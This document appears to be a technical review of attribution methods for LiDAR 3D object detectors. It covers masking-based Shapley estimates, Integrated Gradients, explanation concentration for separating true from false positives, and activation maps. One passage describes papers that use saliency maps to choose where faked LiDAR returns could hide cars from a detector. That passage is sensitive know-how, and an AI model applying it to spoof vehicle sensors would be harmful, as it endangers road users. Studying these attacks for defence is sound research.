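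Computing this exactly takes $2^n$ detector runs. Even 20 voxels would need about a million, or nearly five hours at 60 runs a second, and a street scan has thousands of filled voxels. Kuroki and Yamasaki therefore sample random masks at a few keep-rates. With $L$ rates, they use $1/(L+1), 2/(L+1), \dots, L/(L+1)$, so four rates would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For each one they run the detector on $N$ masked scans, and then they average the results:

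$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\mathbb{E}[f s_i] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i]}{\mathbb{E}[s_i]\,(1-\mathbb{E}[s_i])}.$$

In each term, $f$ is the similarity for a random mask at the $l$-th keep-rate, and $s_i$ is 1 if the mask keeps point $i$ and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the covariance of $s_i$ and $f$, and the denominator is the variance of $s_i$.

At one step in the derivation, Kuroki and Yamasaki assume that the similarity is independent of whether the mask keeps point $i$. Taken literally, this would make the covariance zero for every point, and there would be nothing left to explain. The formula is sound anyway. For a variable that is either 0 or 1, the covariance divided by the variance is exactly

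$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid s_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid s_i = 0],$$

the average similarity with the point minus the average similarity without it. The derivation counts each pair of masks twice and arrives at double this value, and the independence assumption then removes one of the two equal halves. The errors that remain come from using a limited number of masks and a few keep-rates instead of the full range from 0 to 1.

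The formula gives the following results for the three voxels at a keep-rate of 0.5.

| Voxel | Average similarity when present | Average similarity when missing | OccAM | Covariance form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The covariance scores add up to 0.8, which is the similarity with all three voxels (1) minus the similarity with none (0.2). If masks keep voxels independently of each other, the two methods are related by

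$$\text{OccAM score} = \text{average similarity} + (1 - p)\times\text{covariance score},$$

where $p$ is the probability of keeping the point. OccAM thus adds the same constant to every point, in this case 0.6. At a single keep-rate, both methods rank the points in the same order. With OccAM's distance-dependent probability, the factor $1 - p$ shrinks as the distance grows, so a distant point gets a slightly lower score than a near one with the same effect. This hardly matters on one car, but it can matter when comparing the car with a wall 30 m behind it.

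The constant does matter when someone adds up the scores. Suppose all 260 points on the parked car had an OccAM score of 1 and the other 119,740 points in the scan had 0.3. The car would hold only 0.7% of the total score, and a reader might conclude that the detector relied almost entirely on the background. In the covariance form, the background would add nothing to the total. A colour scale that starts at zero has the same problem, because it shows an irrelevant hedge in a middling shade.

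OccAM's scores also make it hard to see which points count against a detection. A point that lowers the similarity has a negative covariance score, but its OccAM score is still positive and only slightly below those of irrelevant points.

*BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023) shows how large the constant can be in D-RISE, the image version of the method. In patches of photographs whose removal changed the similarity by less than 0.005, D-RISE gave the pixels an average score of 0.33. The paper's own method, with four keep-rates, gave them about 0.0000014. That method divides each patch's score among 1,024 pixels, so the fairer figure is 0.0015 per patch, which is still more than 200 times smaller than D-RISE's score.

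Signed scores also make it possible to investigate missed objects. The similarity can be measured against an annotated box instead of a detection, as Kuroki and Yamasaki did for a person whom an image detector had missed. The background had negative scores, and after they masked a few of the most negative pixels, the detector found the person. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because they chose those pixels for their estimated effect on the same similarity. The approach could also work for a child whom a LiDAR detector misses, provided that some of the masked scans produce a box overlapping the child. Otherwise, every similarity is zero, and so is every score in the map.

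### The keep-rate changes the map

Suppose now that B also matters. In one scene, the similarity is 1 if either A or B is kept and 0.2 if both are removed, so adding A helps only when B is missing. In another, the similarity is 1 if both are kept and 0.2 otherwise, so adding A helps only when B is present. A's covariance score therefore depends on the keep-rate, which determines how often B is present.

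| | Keep-rate 0.15 | Keep-rate 0.5 | Keep-rate 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone is enough | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| The detector needs both | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

Low keep-rates favour points that can support a detection with little else around them, while high keep-rates favour points that the detector can't do without. OccAM's standard setting of 0.15 at 25 m is low, so its maps tend to underrate points that work only in combination. An engineer who wants to know which small obstruction could make the detector miss a car would learn more from a high keep-rate, but may need many more runs before removing so few points changes the detection.

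In the BSED experiments, D-RISE maps of the same detection changed visibly with the keep-rate, and some rates produced seriously misleading maps. The most informative rate differed between objects. These results are the main argument for averaging over several rates.

Kuroki and Yamasaki also measured how much the averaging helps, using an insertion test on the COCO image dataset. The test starts from a black image, adds pixels in order of their score and tracks how quickly the detection recovers. A higher value means a better ranking. D-RISE reached 0.636 and BSED with a single keep-rate reached 0.642, a similar result, as expected, because the two methods rank pixels almost identically. With four keep-rates, BSED reached 0.667. In the reverse test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, the difference between D-RISE and the four-rate version was not statistically significant on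 COCO.

Some of BSED's improvement over D-RISE may come from using more masks. BSED runs 6,000 masks at each keep-rate, and one map took 174 s, compared with 47 s for D-RISE, which suggests that D-RISE ran about a quarter as many masks in total. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of detector runs. For LiDAR, running PointPillars on 3,000 masks at each of four keep-rates would take about 200 s per scan at OccAM's speed.

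Four keep-rates also leave a noticeable error. Because a black image should produce no detection, the scores in a map should add up to the similarity on the full image, which is at most 1. On COCO they missed this total by 0.51 on average with one keep-rate, 0.30 with two and 0.18 with four. The scores are therefore estimates of Shapley values and lack some of their exact properties.

### Regions that matter together

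Averaging over keep-rates removes the dependence on any one rate, but it also hides whether the detector needs both A and B or only one of them. The Shapley values of A and B are 0.4 each in both scenes above. If A and B are the two rear corners of a car, a lamppost in front of one corner could make the detector miss the car when it needs both, but does no harm when either is enough.

An interaction measures this difference. For two voxels with nothing else in the scene that matters, it is

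$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing),$$

where $v(AB)$ is the similarity with both voxels and $v(\varnothing)$ the similarity with neither. It is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.2 = -0.8$ if either voxel is enough, and $1 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8$ if the detector needs both. A negative value means that the voxels can stand in for each other, and a positive one that they work together.

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) uses Shapley values and interactions to explain image detectors. Its method, VX-CODE, searches for patches that jointly affect the class and the position of the box. On photographs, it identified important regions more accurately than the leading methods in the comparison.

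VX-CODE chooses patches step by step and, according to the supplement to *Explaining Object Detectors* (2026), can do so by either inserting or deleting them. The two scenes show why both methods are useful. If the detector needs both A and B, inserting A into an empty scene does nothing, so a search that adds one patch at a time has no basis for choosing A over C. Deleting A from the full scene, however, immediately reduces the similarity. If either A or B is enough, deleting A does nothing, but inserting it into an empty scene immediately restores the detection.

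There appears to be no published LiDAR version of VX-CODE. In principle, voxels could replace image patches and OccAM's similarity measure could replace the one for images, but the search would require too many detector runs to be practical. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) showed for image classifiers that this kind of search can reduce the computation from exponential to quadratic in the number of patches. That is manageable for a photograph divided into a few dozen patches. If a search tries every remaining voxel at each step, ranking 1,000 voxels around one car takes about 500,000 detector runs, or more than two hours with PointPillars at 60 runs a second. The search would also have to start again for every box in the scan, because the best next voxel depends on the box being explained, whereas OccAM covers all the boxes with the same 3,000 runs.

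## Following gradients back from a box to the input

An engineer who has the detector's weights doesn't need thousands of masked scans to see what affects a box. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, can work out how one output responds to every input value at once. It starts at the output, for example the "car" score of one box, and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input. The result for each input value $x_i$ is the partial derivative

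$$g_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

where $F$ is the chosen score and $x$ is the whole input. If $g_i$ is 0.2, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all inputs, and these already form an attribution map. Papers call the method plain gradients, input gradients or "backprop".

A derivative only describes the effect of small changes, and a small change may not affect a detection that has more evidence than it needs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although removing the feature (setting $x=0$) would lower the output to 0. Detection scores level off in a similar way. If the network converts its raw output into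 a score $p$ between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, the slope of that last step is $p(1-p)$. This slope is 0.09 for the parked car at 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.99, so the step alone would shrink every gradient in the map ninefold as the detector became more confident. Differentiating the raw output avoids this, but earlier layers can level off too.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients (IG) to deal with flat regions. The method starts from a baseline, an input that stands for "no information", and changes it into the real input along a straight line, taking the gradient at every stage. For a baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

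$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is exactly the change in the output.

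The same holds for any number of features, provided that $F$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. This property is completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

If the parked car scores 0.9 and the baseline scores 0.01, the values in the map add up to 0.89. An engineer can therefore calculate what share of the total each part of the scene received. OccAM's maps don't allow this because they add a constant to every point.

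A program has to approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking the total every time. Captum, the software library that Gu and colleagues used, defaults to 50 steps, according to its *Integrated Gradients* page. At that setting, explaining all 18 boxes in a KITTI sweep takes 900 backward passes, compared with 18 for plain gradients.

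Completeness is one of several axioms behind IG. Another requires the same map for any two networks that always give the same outputs, however different they are inside. Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy these axioms, but the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with the same role and the same values. This is weaker support for IG than it may seem because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such proofs fix the type of attribution and the path in advance.

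The Shapley value also rests on axioms but can give different attributions from IG. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3 and whose baselines are both 0. The first feature is smaller all along the straight line from baseline to input, so IG gives it full credit for the output of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5, because it averages over both orders of switching the features from baseline to their actual values, and the output rises only at the second switch. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

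### What the baseline leaves out

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. But a feature equal to its baseline value has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so it gets no attribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a photograph of a black camera, where the black pixels almost certainly help the network recognise the camera, yet IG gives them zero. Erion, Janizek and colleagues, in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), instead average over many baselines taken from the dataset, so that no single value is unimportant by definition.

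For PointPillars, the obvious baseline is a pseudo-image of zeros, which is what the detector would compute if no pulse came back. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical data, distinguishes two requirements for a baseline. "Basic missingness" requires only that the baseline's score for the class is near zero, while "semantic missingness" also requires a plausible input that closely resembles the real one. Zeros probably meet the basic requirement, but they can't meet the semantic one because a sweep on a street always contains returns from the road. Meeting both would require a sweep of the same street without the parked car, which the sensor never recorded.

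IG also averages over gradients from pseudo-images unlike any that the detector saw in training. Halfway between zeros and the real pseudo-image, every feature has half its value. Removing half the points from the street wouldn't have this effect, because each feature is the largest value that any point in its pillar produced, and many of these maxima would stay the same.

### Stopping at the pseudo-image

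Gu and colleagues still had good reason to use the pseudo-image, because the rest of PointPillars processes it as an ordinary image and existing software for plain gradients and IG therefore works without changes. They computed each attribution map from the score of the box's predicted class.

The map has no height dimension because each cell covers a whole pillar, which is 16 cm wide and 4 m tall on KITTI and 33 cm wide and 6 m tall on Waymo. A 0.8 m by 0.6 m pedestrian box covers about 19 cells on KITTI but only four or five on Waymo.

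Stopping at the pseudo-image also leaves the detector's first small network unexplained. A high score for a cell doesn't show whether the detector responded to the points' height, their intensity or their position in the pillar. Each of the cell's 64 features has its own score, but these scores are hard to interpret individually because the features have no assigned meaning.

### Sliding an object's points towards a corner

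Saliency-LiDAR, the attribution method in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, works directly on LiDAR points. The first version appeared in *Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients* (You, Hau and colleagues, 2024). Both papers study how an attacker could hide objects from a detector by faking LiDAR returns, and both use the method's saliency maps to choose where to interfere.

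The method first separates an object's points from the background. It then picks a base point $b_0$, by default the corner of the region around the object that is nearest to the sensor, and moves the points away from it in $M = 25$ steps. At step $N$, point $p_j$ is at

$$p'_j = b_0 + \frac{N}{M}\,(p_j - b_0).$$

The formula applies only to the two horizontal coordinates. At the first step, a 4 m car is only 16 cm long but keeps its full height, and at step 25 it is back to full size. At each step, the program puts the points back into the background, runs the detector, and keeps only the gradients of the predictions that best overlap the region. It adds these up over the steps to score each point.

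Where the detector's output is flat, summing gradients along a path should work better than the single gradient that Zheng and colleagues took when they slid points towards an object's centre. But completeness, the guarantee that the attributions add up to the change in the detector's output, requires that output to be continuous. It can jump whenever a point crosses into another cell, so the attributions may not add up. A point moving 2 m along one axis crosses into another cell about a dozen times. The check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend would measure the difference.

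The path starts from something closer to a thin post at the corner of the region than to an absence of the object, so the scores partly explain why the detector detects a car instead of a post. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* also tests the sensor as the base point, which draws the whole object towards the vehicle. Maps from the two base points were about equally useful for choosing what to attack. In the same kind of test, 10 steps did fairly well, and more than 25 brought no consistent improvement.

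To combine objects, Saliency-LiDAR rotates them into a common orientation and divides each region into a 64-by-32 grid seen from above. It adds the point scores in each cell, then adds the grids from all the scenes to produce one map for "car" and another for "pedestrian".

This discards the height of the points and everything particular to one detection. A map for the class "car" can suggest where a detector usually finds its evidence (mostly along the edges, in these studies), but not why it gave the parked car a score of 0.9 or mistook a hedge for a car. The path never changes a point's intensity, so the map can't show whether reflectivity mattered. The method adds the grids without rescaling them, so objects with many points or large gradients count for more than sparse ones. You et al. built their map from 400 KITTI scenes, using only cars 5 to 8 m ahead, where a car can have thousands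 of points, so the map may not apply to cars at 40 m.

The point scores may not be very precise. When You and colleagues used the scores to choose which points to displace, they hid cars from the detector about as often as when they chose points at random. They suggest this is because the areas they targeted already contained the most important points, but the scores didn't help consistently over the whole car either.

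Computing the gradients took about 52 s per scene on an older graphics card, so 400 scenes would take just under six hours. An attacker only has to do this once per class.

### How much of the attribution lies inside the box

Both Saliency-LiDAR and the pseudo-image maps produce pictures that a person has to interpret. Gu and colleagues wanted a number that a program could use instead. Earlier studies had found that relying too heavily on context can make image classifiers and 3D detectors less accurate, so the team measured how much of each map lies inside the predicted box and called this Explanation Concentration (XC).

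For each cell $c$ of the pseudo-image, let $a_c$ be the sum of the positive attributions over its 64 features. Summing only the positive ones prevents them from cancelling out against the negative ones. XC ignores every cell with $a_c$ below 0.1. Let $K$ be the set of cells that remain and $B$ the set of cells inside the box, which Gu and colleagues enlarge by 20 cm on every side so that it includes points on the object's edge. The two versions of XC are

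$$XC_\text{sum} = \frac{\sum_{c \in K \cap B} a_c}{\sum_{c \in K} a_c}, \qquad XC_\text{count} = \frac{|K \cap B|}{|K|}.$$

Suppose 30 cells inside the box have an attribution of 0.2 each, while outside it nine cells have 0.2 each and one outlier has 4.2. The attributions add up to 6 both inside and outside the box, so $XC_\text{sum}$ is 0.5. $XC_\text{count}$ is 30/40, or 0.75, because the outlier counts as only one cell. Gu and colleagues found such outliers in their maps, and the count usually worked better than the sum in their tests.

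They also compute both versions from the negative attributions. With two attribution methods, this gives eight scores per box.

The settings affect small objects most. Enlarging a pedestrian's box by 20 cm on each side increases its area from 0.48 to 1.2 square metres, so 60% of the area counted as inside the box is outside the original one. The threshold of 0.1 is also not comparable between the two methods, because IG values are in units of the detector's score, while plain gradients measure the change in score per unit of a feature. The same threshold may therefore remove very different shares of the two maps.

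Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing attribution methods by the share of attribution that falls inside an object's box, but rejected the idea. A network may legitimately use the surroundings, as in their photograph of a butterfly on a leaf. A low share could also come from a mistake by the network or a flaw in the attribution method, and the share alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. XC is ambiguous in the same way, although it could still help sort good boxes from bad ones.

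### Sorting true from false positives

To test this on KITTI and Waymo, Gu and colleagues sorted the boxes by XC and checked whether true positives ranked highest. For KITTI, they trained three PointPillars models on 3,712 sweeps and averaged the results. Each model produced about 67,000 boxes. For Waymo, they trained one model on a fifth of the dataset and used 94,000 boxes from 800 sweeps.

Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). If a program accepts only boxes with XC values above a threshold, precision is the share of accepted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of all true positives that it accepts. AUPR summarises precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the share of true positives among the boxes for a random one.

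The table gives the AUPR for each predicted class, with the best of the four XC scores for each attribution method.

| | Random | Distance | Point count | Best XC from IG | Best XC from plain gradients | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI cars | 0.391 | 0.636 | 0.666 | 0.749 | 0.836 | 0.948 |
| KITTI pedestrians | 0.071 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 0.190 | 0.572 | 0.759 |
| KITTI cyclists | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.270 | 0.554 | 0.829 |
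| Waymo vehicles | 0.377 | 0.595 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.827 | 0.973 |
| Waymo pedestrians | 0.176 | 0.121 | 0.147 | 0.192 | 0.340 | 0.829 |
| Waymo cyclists | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.394 | 0.791 |

For KITTI pedestrians, the best XC score outperformed the number of points in the box by 129% (0.572 versus 0.250). The paper's headline claim of more than 100% is based on gains like this one. The gain was only 26% for KITTI cars. For Waymo pedestrians it was 131%, but the point count did worse there than a random ranking, and the gain over the random ranking was 93%.

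The detector's own class score outperformed XC for every class on both datasets. It also requires no extra computation, because the detector outputs it with every box, while XC needs at least one extra backward pass per box. The class score is therefore the better choice if only one number is used to filter out false positives.

XC looked weaker still when Gu and colleagues repeated the calculation with false positives as the class to be found. For Waymo pedestrians, the best XC score reached 0.889, compared with 0.897 for distance to the sensor, 0.925 for the point count and 0.979 for the class score.

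The best score for all three KITTI classes was $XC_\text{count}$ from *negative* plain gradients, which come from features that would lower the class score if they increased. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a high XC means the detector based the box on evidence from the object itself. The positive version was nearly as good, at 0.557 for pedestrians compared with 0.572. Each cell has 64 features, and if the class score is sensitive to the cell, some of them probably have positive gradients and others negative. Both versions may therefore measure much the same thing, namely whether the score is sensitive mainly to cells in and around the box.

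### Why plain gradients did better than IG

IG requires more computation than plain gradients and has better theoretical properties, but its best XC score for KITTI pedestrians was only a third as high, and worse than the point count. Gu and colleagues traced part of the difference to the factor $x_i - x'_i$. With a baseline of zeros, this factor is zero in every empty cell, so IG gives nonzero scores only to the few filled cells, mostly those in and near the box.

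This makes a map easier to read, but it also makes false positives look like true positives. Suppose a detector mistakes a hedge for a pedestrian. The gradients exceed the threshold in 500 cells, and the box covers 40 of them, so $XC_\text{count}$ is 0.08. If only 50 of the 500 cells contain points and 30 of those are in the box, $XC_\text{count}$ with IG is 0.6, which could easily belong to a real pedestrian. In Gu and colleagues' data, almost all false positives had an XC below 0.2 with plain gradients, but with IG they were spread from 0 to 1.

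Gu and colleagues then recalculated the scores for KITTI without the multiplication, which is optional in Captum. The table gives the AUPR averaged over each method's four XC scores, so the values are lower than the best ones above.

| | IG | IG without the multiplication | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.721 |
| Pedestrians | 0.149 | 0.321 | 0.547 |
| Cyclists | 0.243 | 0.282 | 0.490 |

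Removing the multiplication raised the result for pedestrians by 115%, but it closed only 43% of the gap to plain gradients for pedestrians and 16% for cyclists, and it made the result for cars slightly worse. Something else must account for the rest of the gap. Without the multiplication, the two methods differ only in where they take the gradient. Plain gradients use the real pseudo-image, while integrated gradients use the whole line from zero to it. The unrealistic inputs on that line may be the reason, but Gu and colleagues didn't test this.

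One proposed explanation for why empty cells matter is that pedestrians usually fill their boxes with points, while cars are mostly hollow, with points on the outside. If so, cars should benefit most from keeping the empty cells, but cars were the only class that got worse.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give a more general reason not to assume that IG is better in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have on its own. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The paper proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, attributions from these methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the output responds to changes near the actual input.

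Suppose a model's output depends on a single feature $x$. The output is 0 at the baseline $x=0$, rises to 1 at $x=0.8$ and falls back to 0.9 at the actual input $x=1$. By completeness, IG gives the feature a score of 0.9. The slope at $x=1$ is $-0.5$, so a small increase in the feature would lower the output, but an engineer might conclude the opposite from the positive score. The plain gradient has the correct sign here, although it would miss the feature's importance in the flat example from Sundararajan and colleagues.

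The theorems show that completeness doesn't guarantee a more useful map. The XC results don't follow from them, because telling true from false positives is a different task from predicting the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly with many changed inputs. For example, an engineer can check whether the detector would still find a car without the lamppost beside it by removing the lamppost's points and running the detector again.

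### Combining XC with the class score

XC could still be useful if it contained information that the class score lacks. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden units to label each KITTI box as a true or false positive. Its inputs were the class score and either one or all four of the XC scores from plain gradients. They trained separate networks for each class, and for boxes with fewer than 100 points and boxes with more.

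| AUPR | Class score alone | With all four XC scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, under 100 points | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Pedestrians, under 100 points | 0.492 | 0.540 |
| Cyclists, under 100 points | 0.765 | 0.779 |
| Cars, 100 points or more | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pedestrians, 100 points or more | 0.911 | 0.920 |
| Cyclists, 100 points or more | 0.947 | 0.946 |

The only sizeable gain was for pedestrians with few points, where AUPR rose by almost 10%. These cases matter because the class score by itself ranks them poorly. One XC score alone, the negative count, raised AUPR to 0.527.

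However, the test is flawed because Gu and colleagues duplicated the data four times before splitting them for five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth. Copies of the same box could therefore end up in both the training and test sets. If there were four copies of each box and the split was random, the chance that a test box had at least one copy in the training set would be $1 - 0.2^3$, or more than 99%. Gu and colleagues added a little noise to the training copies, but not enough to make them different boxes.

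This leak probably has little effect, because a network with five inputs and three hidden units has only about 20 weights and can't memorise thousands of boxes. But the gain it might have inflated is only 0.048, and a clean split would have been easy to make. Splitting by sweep or by drive would be better still, since the same pedestrian can appear in several sweeps.

A second problem is that Gu and colleagues didn't try adding information that is easier to compute, such as the exact number of points or the size of the box. Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023) used such information in *LMD*, without any attribution maps. They described each box with 90 numbers, including its position and size, the number and reflectivity of its points, and statistics on the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression had deleted. They fitted a classifier to one set of sweeps and tested it on another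 set.

Riedlinger and colleagues report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen true positive ranks above a randomly chosen false one. For PointPillars on KITTI, the 90 features raised it only from 0.953 to 0.959. On nuScenes, it rose from 0.813 to 0.928, and the box's position, size, heading, class and score alone reached 0.900. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gu and colleagues, because Riedlinger and colleagues pooled the classes and counted any box with an overlap of at least 0.5, seen from above, as correct. But they show that, at least on nuScenes, features that take little computation can add a lot to a class score. Showing that XC is worth its extra computation, for example as a check while the car is driving, would require evidence that adding it to these features improves the ranking further.

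Gu also tried using XC during training, in a master's thesis with the same title as the paper. The thesis added a training term based on the XC scores of the detector's boxes. This could make the detector more accurate, but only when the term was applied to the right boxes.

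## Activation maps taken from inside the network

Gu and colleagues traced gradients back to the pseudo-image. Activation methods use a deeper layer, where the network has already combined neighbouring cells into features that may respond to shapes such as the corner of a car. An activation map takes one forward pass and at most one backward pass, whereas OccAM requires running the detector thousands of times.

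### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for image classifiers with a particular final stage. The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs a set of feature maps, coarse grids that each record how strongly one feature appears at each position. The network averages each feature map over all positions and adds up the averages, with a learned weight for each class:

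$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $S^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $w_k^c$ is the learned weight and $Z$ is the number of positions. Swapping the two sums expresses the score as a sum over positions, so the bracket on the right gives each position's contribution to the score.

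Most networks do more than average after their last convolution, so they have no such weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the average gradient instead:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

where $y^c$ is the class score before the network converts it into a probability, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. Selvaraju and colleagues take the features from the last convolutional layer because these are the most specific to a class and still have positions. In the VGG classifier, that layer has only 14 by 14 positions, so the map is coarse.

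### Why Grad-CAM marks every car

Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, so an engineer could replace the class score with the score of a single box. The resulting map would still not be specific to that box, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient across positions and so discards information about location.

A feature that responds to the rear corners of cars might have the value 2 at the parked car, 2 at the next car in the row and 0 at two positions on the road. The gradient of the parked car's score with respect to this feature is 0.4 at the car's own position and 0 at the other three. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature values by the average gradient, 0.1, which gives both cars a value of 0.2 on the map. The map shows where the scene contains car-like features, even though the parked car's box didn't depend on the other car. When Liu and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on KITTI, the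 highest-scoring point lay inside the detected object in only 9% of cases.

The choice of layer also matters, because a LiDAR detector's last layers represent the scene in bird's-eye view, without height. An explanation that shows height has to use the 3D layers before the detector flattens the scene.

### Averaging the kernels

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Activation Maps for Interpreting 3D Object Detection*, adapted CAM to voxel-based detectors without using gradients. They wanted to keep empty cells empty. An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the features. If the kernel is 3 by 3, a single filled cell affects the output in nine cells, which blurs a sparse scan. Chen and colleagues replace each kernel with the average of its weights:

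$$\mathrm{Map}_c(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^k(x,y)\,\bar w_k^c, \qquad \bar w_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} w_k^c(i,j),$$

where $K$ is the number of feature maps and $N$ is the number of weights in a kernel. With one feature map, a cell with the value 5 and an average weight of 0.2 gives a score of 1 in that cell and 0 in its eight neighbours.

The average does not reflect how the weights are arranged. A kernel with 8 in the middle and −1 in the eight surrounding cells responds strongly to an isolated filled cell, but its weights average to zero, so it contributes nothing to the map. The method also keeps a cell empty only if its features are still zero at the chosen layer, and by the end of the network, earlier convolutions have spread features into many cells that had no points. Chen and colleagues saw activity outside the point cloud in the last-layer maps of SECOND.

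Chen and colleagues compared activation maps from SECOND, PV-RCNN and Part-A2 by visually inspecting KITTI scenes. Part-A2, from *From Points to Parts* (2019), is a two-stage detector that also estimates where on an object each point lies. All three detectors had strong activity near the centres of real cars. SECOND had the most stray activity and the lowest average precision for cars, at 78.6%, compared with 79.4% for Part-A2 and 83.6% for PV-RCNN. Chen and colleagues concluded that the maps matched the detectors' performance.

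This is weak evidence. A few scenes can't establish how often a detector makes false detections, and a random ordering of three detectors would match their accuracy ranking one time in six. The match also follows partly from how the maps are computed. Many anchor-based heads end in kernels that cover only one cell, and averaging such a kernel leaves it unchanged. The map is then the detector's raw class score, apart from a constant factor and offset, so it will agree with the detections whatever evidence the detector used.

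Maps from earlier layers are more informative. For PV-RCNN, Chen and colleagues split the 3D features into five layers by height. The second from the bottom contained mostly road, the third had strong activity at all six cars in the scene, and the top two had little activity. Such a map can help an engineer check what a layer responds to, but it covers the whole scene, so it can't explain a particular box.

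### Weighting features by one box's gradients

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, solved the problem of the other cars for image detectors by not averaging the gradient over the whole image. ODAM, short for object detector activation maps, gives every feature at every position its own weight:

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big).$$

$Y$ is one number from one detection, such as its class score or the position of its left edge, and $\circ$ means multiplication position by position. $\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur that smooths the noisy gradients, and its width depends on the object's size. Without the blur, the parked car in the example above gets a score of $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ and the next car gets 0.

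ODAM multiplies feature values by their gradients, which resembles Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. However, ODAM uses features from inside the network and takes a single gradient instead of averaging gradients along a path. Like plain gradients, it can therefore miss a feature whose effect has levelled off.

One map takes about 2 ms to compute, so maps for 18 boxes would take under 40 ms. D-RISE takes about three minutes for an image with 5,000 masks, according to Zhao and Chan.

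In crowded images, some of the score is still assigned to neighbouring objects. Zhao and Chan reduced this by training the detector with two extra penalties, one when maps of the same object differ and one when maps of different objects are similar. They then used the maps to decide whether two overlapping boxes show one person or two. Cars rarely overlap when seen from above, so LiDAR detectors have less need of this check. The training also makes the maps less useful as evidence, because distinct maps no longer show that the detector would have kept the objects apart without the penalties.

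### FFAM: breaking features into concepts

Liu and colleagues brought gradient weighting to the 3D layers of LiDAR detectors. Their method, FFAM (feature factorization activation map), adds a second set of weights that doesn't depend on the box. These weights come from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as a product of two smaller tables. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018), which inspired FFAM, had used NMF to find object parts in the features of image networks.

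FFAM takes its features from the third of the four blocks in the detector's 3D network. They form a matrix $F$ with a row for each of the $n$ filled voxels and a column for each of the $C$ feature channels. NMF looks for two matrices without negative entries whose product is as close as possible to $F$:

$$F \approx HW, \qquad H \in \mathbb{R}^{n\times r},\quad W \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times C}.$$

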